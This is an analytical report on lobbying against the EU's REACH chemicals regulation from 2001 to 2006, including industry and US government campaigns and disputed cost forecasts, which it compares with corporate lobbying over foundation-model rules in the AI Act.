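# The lobbying fight over the EU's REACH chemicals law (2001–2006) as a precedent for lobbying on the AI Act

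## The 2001 chemicals plan and the campaign against it, to October 2003

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's main law on chemicals. The European Commission outlined it in February 2001 and formally proposed it in October 2003. The EU adopted it in December 2006, after a long campaign against it by chemical companies and the US government. Technology companies later lobbied over the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and in particular over its rules for foundation models. These are large AI models trained for many uses, on which other products are built, and the best known are those behind ChatGPT. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead. Comparing the two campaigns can show how far such lobbying follows a pattern.

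Both laws went through the same procedure. With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation. It often publishes a white paper first, a policy outline without legal force, and invites comments. Its formal proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit. Each can amend the text, and it becomes law only when both approve the same version. In the REACH years this procedure was called co-decision. Negotiators for the three institutions now usually settle the final wording in closed meetings called trilogues.

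A lobbyist can therefore try to influence the Commission before it makes a proposal, and Parliament and the national governments afterwards. The Council meets in different groups of ministers, and which group handles a file matters because environment and industry ministers may read the same draft very differently, as they did with REACH.

### The old rules and the White Paper

Before REACH, EU law required companies to test "new" substances, those first marketed after September 1981, before selling more than 10 kilograms a year. "Existing" substances, already on sale by then, were exempt from this requirement, although they made up more than 99% of the volume on the market. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper that led to REACH, put the number of new substances at some 2,700 and the number of existing ones still sold in volumes above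 a tonne a year at about 30,000. National authorities had chosen 140 of these existing substances for full risk assessment and had finished only a small number. Progress was slow partly because authorities could demand more tests only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk, which was hard to prove without test results.

The Commission proposed to put old and new substances under one system by 2012. Anyone who made or imported more than a tonne of a substance a year would have to register it in a central database and provide more data for larger tonnages. Between 1 and 10 tonnes, they would need data only on basic properties, mostly from tests without live animals. Above 100 tonnes, they would have to study long-term effects. Manufacturers, importers and "downstream users", the firms that buy chemicals to make paint, textiles or cars, would also take over risk assessment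 from the authorities.

Substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer, would need authorisation for each use. Under the White Paper, a company could get it by showing that the use presented only a negligible risk. Failing that, it could argue that the use was acceptable given its social and economic benefits, the lack of a safer chemical and the measures taken to limit exposure.

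Some of the plan suited industry. The White Paper proposed raising the old law's 10-kilogram threshold for testing new substances, because the Commission thought it had held back innovation. A later newspaper article, reposted as CorpWatch's *EU*, mistakenly lists that threshold among the burdens of the original plan that industry and governments got removed.

### CEFIC changes its tone

CEFIC, the European Chemical Industry Council, led the opposition in Brussels. It had about 140 staff there, and its members included BASF, Bayer, Dow and ExxonMobil as well as the national chemical associations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying and wanted a stronger law, described the campaign in detail in *Bulldozing REACH* (2005). The group took much of its material from a publication by Inger Schörling, the Green member who steered the White Paper through Parliament.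 The dates and quotations are specific, but the interpretation of CEFIC's motives comes from CEFIC's opponents.

In October 1998 the industry started a voluntary programme to supply information on 1,000 high-volume chemicals by the end of 2004, along with a fund for research into health effects. CEFIC, led from June 2000 by Jean-Pierre Tirouflet of the French producer Rhodia, at first promoted the programme as an alternative to the Commission's plan. The programme would have covered about one in thirty of the substances that the Commission wanted registered.

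Some opponents were already taking a harsher tone. Shortly before Parliament voted on the White Paper, CEFIC's director-general, Alain Perroy, wrote to members that there was "little direct evidence of widespread ill health" from man-made chemicals. The German industry association VCI bought advertisements in *European Voice* and *Der Spiegel* calling for a vote against Schörling's report. Schörling and the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, are both Swedish, and companies portrayed REACH as the project of a country with little chemical production to lose. Parliament softened some passages of the report and added others that went further than the Commission had. It passed the report on 15 November by 242 votes to 196, with 35 abstentions, according to its *Human health, environment, sustainable development* (2001).

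Eggert Voscherau, vice-chairman of BASF, became president of CEFIC in June 2002 and abandoned the earlier conciliatory approach. "We are in effect going to de-industrialise Europe," he said in July 2003, and he called on the Commission to redraft the whole project. He relied heavily on the Lisbon Agenda, EU leaders' 2000 promise to make the EU the world's most competitive economy by 2010. Schörling thought this changed the debate, because opponents could now present REACH as a breach of the EU's own economic policy as well as a cost to one industry. The opponents took their figures from industry-funded forecasts of costs and job losses.

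CEFIC also talked a lot about small firms. This concern had a basis in the White Paper, where the European Commission counted around 36,000 small and medium-sized chemical firms, 96% of the sector, and conceded that sales of a low-volume substance may not pay for extensive testing. Corporate Europe Observatory regards CEFIC's emphasis on small firms as a way to draw attention away from the multinationals, and it may have been. Larger companies also argued that they could leave. John Condon of the drug maker Merck Sharp & Dohme warned the Irish government, which was soon to chair the Council, that if the rules delayed raw materials "we may have to make the products elsewhere".

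In the summer of 2003 Jürgen Strube, also of BASF, became president of the European employers' federation UNICE, so BASF men now led both lobbies. UNICE could speak for downstream users as well as for chemical makers. The legislative process was also moving in the industry's favour. In March 2003 the EU's heads of government had asked the Competitiveness Council, a new group of economy and industry ministers, to take part in work on the law, which environment ministers had largely handled until then. Inside the Commission, the enterprise department won a larger share of the drafting from the environment department.

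On 7 May 2003 the Commission published a full draft online for comment. *Chemicals industry* (European Sources Online, 2003) records that the comment period was eight weeks. The Commission had planned to allow five weeks and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, added three at the request of industry and the US government. It received more than 6,500 comments, about half of them from industry.

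The replies from national governments are more informative than the total. Environmental Expert's *REACH Heads Back to the Drawing Board*, a trade article from that autumn, reviewed the government replies that the Commission had put online by late September, which came from about half the member states. Most of these governments sympathised with the industry over polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, and over intermediates, which factories use up in making other chemicals. The industry had also asked for authorisation to be limited to the best-proven carcinogens and similar substances, and for a central agency to make all decisions, but none of these governments agreed to either. The article criticised the exaggeration on all sides but found the case for a more workable system "far stronger than its critics admit".

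Wallström and the enterprise commissioner, Erkki Liikanen, said the Commission had faced more pressure over REACH than over any other proposal since it took office in 1999. Their two departments had registered well over 1,000 items of correspondence with the industry. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for these in 2004 and the Commission refused, so most of their content is not on record. According to the article on CorpWatch, Dow, Bayer, CEFIC and UNICE denied that they had tried to kill the law and called their lobbying legitimate given the costs.

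### The American campaign

More documents have come out from the American side. Many appear in *A Special Interest Case Study* (2004), which the Democratic minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform wrote for Representative Henry Waxman. Their material came from the Environmental Health Fund, a small environmental group in Boston that had collected e-mails, cables and memoranda through freedom-of-information requests and from anonymous sources. This means that a campaign group gathered the documents and an opposition party chose among them in an election year. But several of the documents are public, so readers can check the staff's claims against them.

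The minority staff described a campaign that the Bush administration mounted "at the request of the U.S. chemical industry". They contrasted it with a 1998 letter in which Vice President Al Gore told the Commerce and State departments not to discourage European limits on phthalates, a group of plastic softeners. Officials at Commerce and the US Trade Representative's office did begin meeting chemical companies about the White Paper as soon as it appeared. But *EU White Paper*, a Commerce Department briefing from early 2002, suggests that the industry was less of an instigator. It complained of the companies' "apparent lethargy" and said that Commerce officials knew of none that had sent the Commission any recommendations. The officials had advised the industry to settle on a position quickly to influence the draft.

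Industry was impatient with officials too. *REACH and the Long Arm of the Chemical Industry* (DiGangi, 2004) quotes a September 2001 message in which an employee of the American Chemistry Council, the main trade association of US chemical companies, complained that officials did not see themselves as "joint partners". DiGangi worked for the Environmental Health Fund, and his article is as partisan as the staff report, but it shows officials and companies each urging the other to do more.

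On 21 March 2002 the US State Department sent a cable, *USG Views on the EU Chemicals Policy* (2002), to 36 diplomatic posts outside the EU, in countries that ranked high as suppliers of chemicals, toys, textiles and similar goods to the EU. It carried Secretary of State Colin Powell's name, but cables from Washington routinely do, so this isn't evidence that he took a personal interest. The department asked the posts to raise the plan with ministries and local businesses and to hand over a "nonpaper", an unsigned statement of US views. In it, officials supported the EU's aim of protecting health and the environment but described the proposed system as apparently costly, burdensome and possibly unworkable. DiGangi wrote that the cable also asked embassies inside the EU to act, but the address lines show that those embassies received a copy for information. A separate message had already gone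 to EU governments.

Powell also told the posts that restrictions on just four chemicals put $8.8 billion worth of US products at risk. The chemicals were acrylonitrile, propylene oxide, 1,3-butadiene and phenol. When a campaigner asked the Environmental Protection Agency where the figure came from, the head of its toxics office replied that it came from a draft study by the American Chemistry Council (Auer 2002, *Question on US Nonpaper*). According to the minority staff, the council reached the total by assuming that the EU could ban imports of computers and other goods. The staff found no evidence that anyone in government had checked it.

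A year later the cooperation was much closer. On 3 April 2003, industry representatives met US officials and presented arguments for the government to use. Barbara Norton, who worked for the US Trade Representative, reported on the meeting to trade groups the next day (Norton 2003, *Readout on EU Chemicals*). Her superior, Catherine Novelli, had "tasked" the companies with drawing up "themes". The chemical industry brought five, all about procedure. It wanted the EU to consult its trading partners, use international forums, carry out a cost-benefit analysis with attention to small firms and downstream users, take account of comments, and do all of this before issuing a formal draft.

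The chip maker Intel brought five more, about substance:

- an exemption for industrial uses with minimal exposure
- an exemption for "articles", meaning finished goods
- a burden of proof that would let a firm keep using a chemical until testing was complete
- flexibility over who bears the burden of testing
- acceptance of existing international tests

A smaller chemical association added that REACH would stifle new and safer chemicals, which made 11.

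The meeting also agreed on which countries to target. Germany, the UK, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland headed the list because they produced large amounts of chemicals and of goods made with them. The group wanted a different approach for Sweden and Finland, to "neutralize their environmental arguments", and hoped Nokia, Ericsson or Volvo might help. Representatives of Siemens, Agilent, Intel and two trade associations each agreed to coordinate comments for one or two countries. Norton noted that only a demand from the "EU heavyweights" for a real cost-benefit analysis would stop the Commission, and that only other ministers or heads of state could take on Wallström.

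Powell's second cable, the US State Department's *EU Chemicals Policy* (2003), went to posts in the EU member states and to the US mission in Brussels on 29 April. It contained several pages of talking points for use with the Commission and national ministries. The minority staff concluded that all 11 industry themes reappear in the cable, and printed six pairs of passages side by side. The similarity is clear in the requests for a full impact assessment and for leaving out most substances in articles, and in the warning about lost innovation, but it is weaker elsewhere. Nothing in the talking points clearly matches Intel's wishes on the burden of proof or on international tests. Corporate Europe Observatory later wrote that the American Chemistry Council had "literally written the official US position". That claim goes further than the documents, which show officials asking companies for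 arguments and then using most of them.

US diplomats also helped the industry's campaign. According to an October 2002 Commerce Department memo quoted by the minority staff, the government set up meetings between the American Chemistry Council and US ambassadors in Italy, Ireland, Spain, Austria and Portugal. In Athens, Ambassador Thomas Miller met Dow Chemical executives to discuss how to approach the Greek government, which then held the Council presidency, and his embassy identified which officials they should see. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific governments and companies in Thailand in February 2003, US officials planned to encourage other delegations to complain to the EU, as Mexico and Japan had done. Ambassador Daniel Coats used the words "German business carries our water" in a report from Berlin on one German company's opposition.

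### The leaders' letter and the October proposal

On 20 September 2003 Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder wrote jointly to the Commission's president, Romano Prodi. They called the draft "too bureaucratic and unnecessarily complicated" (Process Engineering, *REACH proposals do not suit industry*, 2003) and said it would not work in practice. *European Commission presents draft legislation for chemicals regulation* (Leblond, 2003) reported that they also feared "risks of deindustrialization", a phrase close to the one Voscherau had used in July.

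The three governments were the heavyweights Norton had hoped for in April. The minority staff point out the sequence but cite no document that shows how the letter came about, and the governments had their own reasons for sending it. Germany, France and the UK together accounted for almost 57% of the EU's chemical production, according to figures in the European Commission's *Extended Impact Assessment* (2003). Looking back, Wallström was struck most by the member states' lobbying: "the way they lobbied – the national governments!"

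The Commission adopted its formal proposal on 29 October, and its own texts confirm several of the concessions that campaigners and the minority staff described. In the European Commission's *Commission's proposal on Chemicals* (2003), Liikanen announced that polymers would no longer need registration. The May draft had exempted only some of them. Powell's April cable had asked for lighter treatment of "certain polymers", while the German government had asked for all polymers to be exempt for the time being. The proposal also now included a special regime for finished goods, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH); European Chemicals Agency* (2003). The minority staff describe these rules as looser than the earlier ones. The White Paper had been tentative about finished goods, proposing a working group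 to identify which products mattered.

Data requirements fell most for low-volume substances. The May draft would have required a safety assessment for every substance. Liikanen said that companies would no longer need one for substances below 10 tonnes a year and would file less data for registration, and he put the overall saving at about 80%. Process Engineering reported that only substances above 10 tonnes would need testing, around 10,000 instead of 30,000. The European Commission's press release, *Chemicals* (2003), still set the registration threshold at one tonne, so substances between one and 10 tonnes remained covered by the law. In its impact assessment, the Commission argued that the lighter requirements would help small firms without reducing the protection of health and the environment.

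Environmental groups objected strongly to the rule on adequate control. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it would let a company go on selling a substance of very high concern, even where a safer alternative existed, if the company showed that the risk was adequately controlled. The groups replied that nobody can control a chemical that does not break down and builds up in living bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory says the White Paper would have forced companies to replace substances of very high concern whenever a safer one was viable. The Commission's 2001 wording was milder. The Commission wrote of encouraging substitution, and it listed the lack of a safer chemical as a consideration only for uses whose risk was more than negligible. The 2001 plan therefore already exempted uses with negligible risk from the question of alternatives. The October rule widened that exemption,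 since a risk can be adequately controlled without being negligible.

Industry groups still objected. The employers' group UNICE complained in a press release the same day, *REACH* (2003), that the proposal still lacked a comprehensive impact assessment and a proper dialogue with the companies that use chemicals. CEFIC granted that the scope had moved in the right direction but saw no progress on workability. It wanted a central agency in charge of the whole system and decisions based on risk rather than "hazard and tonnage". Judith Hackitt of the UK's Chemical Industries Association called going ahead without a full assessment "a leap of green faith".

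The American Chemistry Council's president, Greg Lebedev, was harsher, dismissing the changes as "a few perfunctory adjustments", according to Painting & Coating Industry's *ACC Says European-Union Plan for Chemicals Policy Remains 'Excessive'* (2003). Two months later, the council told its members in its annual report that its efforts had won "significant concessions" in the same draft.

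## The cost forecasts, the final votes and what lobbying changed, 2002–2006

The Commission published a new estimate with its October 2003 proposal that chemical companies would spend €2.3 billion over 11 years, mostly on testing and registering substances. In its press notice, it said this was over €10 billion less than under the May draft and attributed the drop to changes it had made since then, including reduced duties for downstream users.

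CEFIC's figures were much higher. It first estimated that testing alone would cost €8 billion over ten years. When an EU study in May 2002 put testing at €3.6 billion over 11 years, CEFIC replied that there were other costs and that the total would be €20–30 billion. Corporate Europe Observatory, which reported these figures, gave no breakdown of the total. CEFIC's estimate was also for the White Paper, which contained few detailed rules, so comparing it directly with the €2.3 billion of October 2003 is misleading. The Commission's own figure for the May draft was above €12 billion, about half of CEFIC's.

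The forecasts of job losses caused more alarm. In December 2002 the consultancy Arthur D. Little, working for the German industry federation BDI, estimated that in the worst case Germany would lose 2.35 million jobs and more than 20% of its production. A follow-up in August 2003 lowered the estimate of job losses to 1.7 million. In the spring of 2003 the consultancy Mercer, working for the French chemical industry association, produced similarly bleak figures for France. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Euro Parliament unveils REACH study* (2004) reported that Arthur D. Little, this time working for the European Parliament's industry committee, had forecast a 2.9% loss of GDP.

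The estimated direct costs are under 1% of the chemical industry's sales, too little to explain losses on this scale. Massey (2005), in *Surviving REACH*, a guide for the Swedish campaign group ChemSec, put the industry's EU sales at €556 billion a year, or about €6,100 billion over 11 years. The Commission's estimate of €2.3 billion is 0.04% of that, and CEFIC's €20–30 billion is 0.3–0.5%. SEHN's *New study evaluates environment and health benefits of REACH* gives the Commission's figure as 0.05% of turnover, which implies sales of about €4,600 billion and would raise CEFIC's share to 0.4–0.7%.

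The EU chemical industry employed about 1.2 million people in 2000, according to the European Commission's impact assessment. Arthur D. Little's worst-case forecast of job losses in Germany alone was nearly twice that number. Most of the losses would therefore have had to be in other industries that buy chemicals or depend on companies that do.

### Why the forecasts differed

Under REACH, a manufacturer has to decide whether future sales of each substance justify the cost of registering it. If it stops selling a substance, its customers may have to change their products, which may affect their own customers. Arthur D. Little and Mercer expected manufacturers to stop selling many substances for this reason, with losses growing along the supply chain. They also included losses from delays in bringing products to market and from the disclosure of trade secrets.

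The Commission's economists argued that customers would usually prevent such losses. Suppose that registering a substance sold in quantities of 10 to 100 tonnes a year costs €163,000, a figure from a later study, and that its maker expects only €120,000 in future profit from it. The maker would do better to withdraw it. But if customers would then have to spend €1 million reformulating their products, they would gain by paying the maker an extra €43,000 to keep selling it. The total loss would then be the €163,000 spent on registration, instead of the more than €1.1 million lost if the substance were withdrawn.

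The European Commission accepted that such bargains could fail. A manufacturer may not know who ultimately uses its substance, users may keep their recipes secret, and a small company may be unable to finance tests. The economists therefore modelled a normal case and one in which substitutes were more expensive to find. In both, companies withdrew only 1–2% of substances, which made up 0.5% of the market by value. The Commission estimated the cost to downstream users at €2.8–5.2 billion, including registration costs that chemical companies would pass on. It expected very limited effects on GDP and jobs, but conceded in the impact assessment that no fully reliable method existed for estimating these costs.

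Arthur D. Little's method drew criticism in Germany too. A group of German research institutes objected that its model was static and ignored the economy's capacity to innovate. A publication from the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, argued that a full assessment had to include the possible benefits of new chemicals and of changing demand.

Frank Ackerman and Rachel Massey of Tufts University made another estimate for the Nordic Council of Ministers, an intergovernmental body. In *The True Costs of REACH* (2004), they added up testing and registration costs, then analysed indirect effects separately. They estimated direct costs at about €3.5 billion, over 50% more than the Commission had. According to the news site edie, they put indirect costs at one and a half times direct costs, whereas Arthur D. Little's latest study had put them at 650 times. Ackerman called the 650-fold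 ratio "a ridiculous notion". Sweden, which strongly supported REACH, promoted the Tufts results, but even a large error in them would not explain most of the gap between the two ratios.

ChemSec (2004) reported hearing from economists, legislators and even industry that "nobody believes these figures anyway". Opponents of REACH kept using the figures, and Corporate Europe Observatory describes the BDI report as a favourite tool of their campaign.

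### KPMG's case studies

In March 2004 the Commission agreed with UNICE and CEFIC to study how REACH would affect individual companies. A group of industry associations hired the consultancy KPMG to do the study, and a committee that included officials, unions and environmental groups monitored it. WWF and the European Environmental Bureau withdrew their support that July because, according to Massey, they thought the method favoured cases in which REACH would hurt business.

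KPMG published its summary in April 2005. Its consultants had traced materials such as paint, engine oil and packaging ink from the companies that used them back to the chemical suppliers. They called a substance vulnerable if registering it would cost more than the present value of its expected profits. Of 46 substances critical to a customer's product, they found two vulnerable, and the supplier of one sold it only as part of a package that was profitable as a whole. Suppliers said they would try to keep their full ranges because customers depended on them. The consultants thought companies were unlikely to leave the EU because of REACH alone.

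Small firms had more reason to worry. At one small supplier, 17% of the product range was vulnerable. Almost all the vulnerable substances KPMG found were sold in quantities below 100 tonnes. One company faced a registration bill of up to 20% of its annual turnover. Massey overstated KPMG's result by writing that it had found registration would not drive low-volume chemicals off the market.

KPMG also found that losing a critical substance could cost its users about ten times as much as registering it. Arthur D. Little was therefore right that withdrawals could be very expensive, but KPMG expected few withdrawals of this kind. KPMG studied only companies that were willing to take part, did not fully cover the cost of authorisation, and never meant its percentages to apply to the whole economy.

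Some of the companies' complaints had little to do with these totals and were reasonable objections to the drafting. Manufacturers feared having to register a new use of a chemical before they could fix a fault on a production line. Suppliers worried about revealing their recipes. Cement and paper producers could not tell whether the rules covered the recycled materials they used.

### The votes of 2005 and 2006

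Parliament held its first reading on 17 November 2005. The Commission accepted 160 of Parliament's amendments, including a package on registration that the three largest political groups had jointly signed. Meanwhile, national governments were working on their own compromise under the British presidency. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) sets out their remaining disagreements. It is a note written for ministers five days before they reached a political agreement on 13 December.

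One dispute was over the roughly 20,000 substances sold in quantities of 1 to 10 tonnes a year, about two-thirds of all those REACH covered. CEFIC wanted companies to submit only "appropriate available information" on them. For *Profits before health and environment*, a Friends of the Earth report, Foster and Mackenzie (2005) asked 31 of CEFIC's corporate members about their positions. Eighteen replied, and eight supported this proposal, mostly by endorsing CEFIC's position in general.

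CEFIC got part of what it wanted. Most governments agreed to require full data for new substances, but for existing ones only if they met criteria for risk and exposure. Denmark and Sweden wanted full data wherever exposure was likely to be widespread. Ireland and Latvia did not want to require full data even for every new substance.

The governments moved the other way on adequate control. Most wanted to bar companies from using adequate control as an argument for substances without a known safe level of exposure, and for those that persist and build up in living things. Ireland, the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Poland opposed the restriction. France wanted authorities to refuse authorisation whenever a suitable alternative existed, although Jacques Chirac had signed the 2003 letter criticising the draft. The British presidency proposed requiring every applicant at least to analyse the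 alternatives.

Parliament and the Finnish presidency settled the remaining differences in trilogues in late 2006. Parliament approved the result on 13 December, the Council adopted it on 18 December, and the law took effect in June 2007. The table compares the three versions.

| | White Paper, 2001 | Proposal, October 2003 | Law, December 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on substances of 1–10 tonnes | Basic properties, mostly without tests on live animals | Fewer data than in the May draft and no safety assessment | Full basic data for new substances and for existing ones that meet risk criteria; for the rest, physical and chemical properties plus available data; no safety assessment |
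| Substitution | Encouraged; alternatives considered if the risk is more than negligible | Alternatives considered only if the company cannot show adequate control | Analysis of alternatives in every application, and a plan to switch if a suitable one exists |
| Adequate control | No such rule, but easier authorisation for negligible risk | Enough to obtain authorisation | Enough, except for substances without a safe threshold or that persist and accumulate |
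| Finished goods | Working group to identify the products that matter | Duties for some dangerous substances that escape from goods, with tonnage counted per type of article | Registration of substances meant to escape; notification of many substances of very high concern; information for consumers on request |

After October 2003, industry won concessions mainly on the data required for low-volume chemicals, while the rules on hazardous substances and finished goods became stricter. Massey had pointed out that importers could avoid the 2003 rules by dividing their goods into many "article types", such as red chairs and blue chairs. The final law counts the total quantity of a substance across all of a producer's or importer's goods. Foster and Mackenzie record that CEFIC had opposed time limits on authorisations, but the law makes every authorisation subject to a time-limited review.

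### Did lobbying weaken the law?

The strongest evidence that lobbying changed REACH concerns the months before October 2003. Several of the changes made then matched requests in Colin Powell's April cable, and the American Chemistry Council took credit for them. Its president, Greg Lebedev, told an industry audience in May 2004 that CEFIC had led the campaign but that his council "put its shoulder to the EU wheel and it paid off", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. He had a reason to claim credit, since he was reporting to the industry that paid for the lobbying. European companies and governments had made many of the same requests, so the match does not show that the Americans were responsible.

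The Commission's explanation is better evidence of industry's overall influence. In its impact assessment, the Commission wrote that it had amended the draft because of the internet consultation, in which about half the comments came from industry. It also explained why it thought industry was partly right. Under the earlier rules, it considered substances in volumes of 1 to 10 tonnes especially likely to be withdrawn, because the cost per tonne was so high. Textile companies, for example, buy many dyes that suppliers make in small quantities and at low margins. At a workshop in September 2003, the Commission concluded that the planned cuts in testing would remove much of that risk.

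Lobbying probably weakened the requirements, but some of those it removed may have cost more than they were worth. The available evidence does not show how much the Commission yielded to pressure and how much it was persuaded.

Lobbying also failed to stop the law. In *Coalition Politics and Chemicals Management in a Regulatory Ambitious Europe*, Selin (2007) used process tracing, which reconstructs how each step led to the next, to ask why REACH passed despite such strong opposition. Selin attributes its passage to a fairly small coalition of green officials, governments and campaign groups that had influential members in the Commission, the Council and Parliament. This explanation is compatible with industry having won concessions along the way.

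Scholars disagree about the decision to give economic officials and ministers a larger role. Campaigners saw it as a victory for industry. Hey, Jacob and Volkery (2006) argued in *Better regulation by new governance hybrids* that involving more departments and committees could make agreement easier, but warned that opponents might go "venue shopping", taking their case to whichever body was most sympathetic. Pasquier (2022) argued in *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance* that the division of work was part of a deliberate strategy to balance safety with competitiveness and keep industry involved.

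Pasquier, a former chemical-company lawyer, wrote this study as a doctoral dissertation at Temple University. He found that the EU withstood the American campaign partly by answering foreign governments' objections in the World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade, which gave the law time to take effect. The size of the EU market also helped, because foreign companies could not easily give it up. But this, too, explains REACH's survival better than its contents.

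*The Structure of Conflict over EU Chemicals Policy* (Lindgren and Persson, 2008) surveyed more than 600 people from public bodies and private organisations. It found that interests and beliefs that cut across borders explained people's positions on REACH much better than national interests did, although neither explanation fitted completely. The dispute was therefore more than one between countries with large chemical industries and countries without them. The survey measured what people wanted and did not test who got their way.

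### Costs and competitiveness after 2007

In a 2018 evaluation, the European Commission recalled that in 2003 it had also expected health benefits of about €50 billion. It described the effects on health and the environment as difficult to quantify, because diseases may appear many years after exposure and there is no clear picture of what would have happened without REACH.

For the same evaluation, the European Commission asked companies and others whether the costs had been worthwhile. Its *Synopsis report of stakeholder consultation* (2018) records 453 replies, 78% of them from businesses and industry associations. Opinion on the cost of registration was evenly balanced. About 40% thought the costs of evaluation, in which authorities check the data and may ask for more, were disproportionate, and about 20% disagreed. Public authorities and campaign groups generally considered the costs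 of every part of the law proportionate. Industry wanted lower costs but valued legal stability and did not want lawmakers to reopen the main text. These answers are opinions, mostly from the companies that bear the costs, and do not measure what REACH cost.

More recent evidence suggests the industry's condition is worse. *Change of tides in European chemical legislation* (Ujaczki and Backmann, 2025), written by two employees of the drug maker Roche, describes falling production volumes, historically low use of factory capacity and a shrinking share of the world market since REACH. Ujaczki and Backmann regard regulation as a persistent burden, mainly because its many separate requirements add up. But they more directly blame Europe's high energy costs, along with cheap American gas and Chinese state support, for the plant closures and falling profits since 2022.

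They draw on earlier reports and acknowledge that isolating any one cause is difficult. REACH applied across the whole EU, so there were no unaffected EU companies to use as a comparison. Companies in the United States and China faced different energy prices and government policies as well as different chemicals laws.

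## Lobbying over foundation models in the AI Act, 2021–2024

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act set no specific duties for foundation models. The Council and Parliament added them later, and technology companies lobbied mainly over what to add, whereas chemical companies had fought duties that were in the Commission's original REACH proposal.

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It would ban a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones in fields such as recruitment, education and policing, and impose few rules or none on most other AI. Foundation models fit this scheme badly, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. If an employer uses one for hiring, the duties could fall on the model's developer (the "provider" in the Act) or on the employer (the "deployer"). *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI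 Act*, by the lawyer Genna (2024), traces the later dispute to this gap in the proposal.

### The Council postpones a decision, 2021–2022

National governments changed their approach several times. A draft from November 2021, when Slovenia chaired the Council, excluded general-purpose AI from the Act unless someone gave it a purpose the Act covered or built it into a covered system. France chaired the Council next, and its June 2022 text applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems before they went on sale, unless the developer's instructions ruled out every high-risk use. This comparison comes from *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University.

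That June, Google told the Commission it could accept keeping technical documentation and informing the companies that build on its models, but it objected to placing most of the burden on developers. In a July paper, it described some of the high-risk requirements as difficult or impossible to meet. In October, the US government sent comments making a similar argument. It said developers have limited control over how others use their systems, so applying the risk-management duties to all of them would be very costly and sometimes unworkable. In November, Microsoft and 22 other companies and research bodies asked the Czech presidency, which had succeeded the French one, to delete the separate chapter on general-purpose AI.

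BusinessEurope, the employers' federation called UNICE during the REACH fight, complained that broad rules for such systems defied "the logic of the risk-based approach". It also warned that leaving the definition of high-risk uses to later legislation would create uncertainty for investors, so business did not simply want delay.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article, drew on documents that the magazine had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. OpenAI was new to Brussels when three of its employees first met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In a seven-page paper sent to Commission and Council officials that September, the company wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but granted that people could put the model, which preceded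 ChatGPT, to high-risk uses.

In the paper, OpenAI described its safeguards at length and asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also asked them to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI and that policymakers had asked for the paper.

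The Council settled its position in December 2022. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that might become part of high-risk ones, but a later implementing act would specify how, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Council of EU*. Wang puts the delay at 18 months after the Act took effect. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* attributes the postponement to a "lobby blitz". The companies had asked for lighter rules, and the French text had become weaker. But the Council had not accepted their main argument, since developers would still have had duties once the Commission had worked out the details.

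### Parliament's position of June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT just before the Council adopted that position, and the debate in Parliament intensified. In early 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating any system that could write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, replied that this would catch many activities that were not risky at all.

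March was the busiest month for lobbying in Parliament that year, with 67 declared meetings on AI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. That month, Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told the Observatory that Microsoft staff had pressed her for voluntary commitments and that OpenAI had asked for "flexibility".

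Parliament dropped a general high-risk label and created a separate category for foundation models. It adopted this position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023).

Under Parliament's text, developers of foundation models would have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and show that they had reduced them through design, testing and analysis. They would also have to use suitable training data and provide extensive documentation to companies building on their models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), developers of generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, would also have to safeguard against unlawful output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament set no computing threshold, so small developers would have the same basic duties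 as large ones, and it did not exempt open-source models.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Parliament had left out the amendment that OpenAI opposed, and Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME that the company "got what they asked for." OpenAI said it had supported a separate category for foundation models. Wang regards the same text as a defeat for the large American companies, because Parliament had added new duties and removed the exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses. Both readings are accurate but incomplete. The companies had avoided the high-risk label, but they faced binding duties that the Commission had never proposed.

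In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

### What the meeting counts measure

Corporate Europe Observatory also found that companies and trade associations had 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that MEPs declared in 2023 (66.8%), up from 56% in 2019–2022. For senior Commission officials, the figure was 84 of 97 (86.6%). Civil society groups had about a tenth of the MEPs' meetings and 12 of the Commission's. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff.

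The group used records for Parliament that the data project Parltrack had collected from declarations on 12 October 2023. It selected meetings whose title or related field mentioned AI in any language, then sorted the lobbyists by type using public information. It does not explain how it counted the Commission's meetings.

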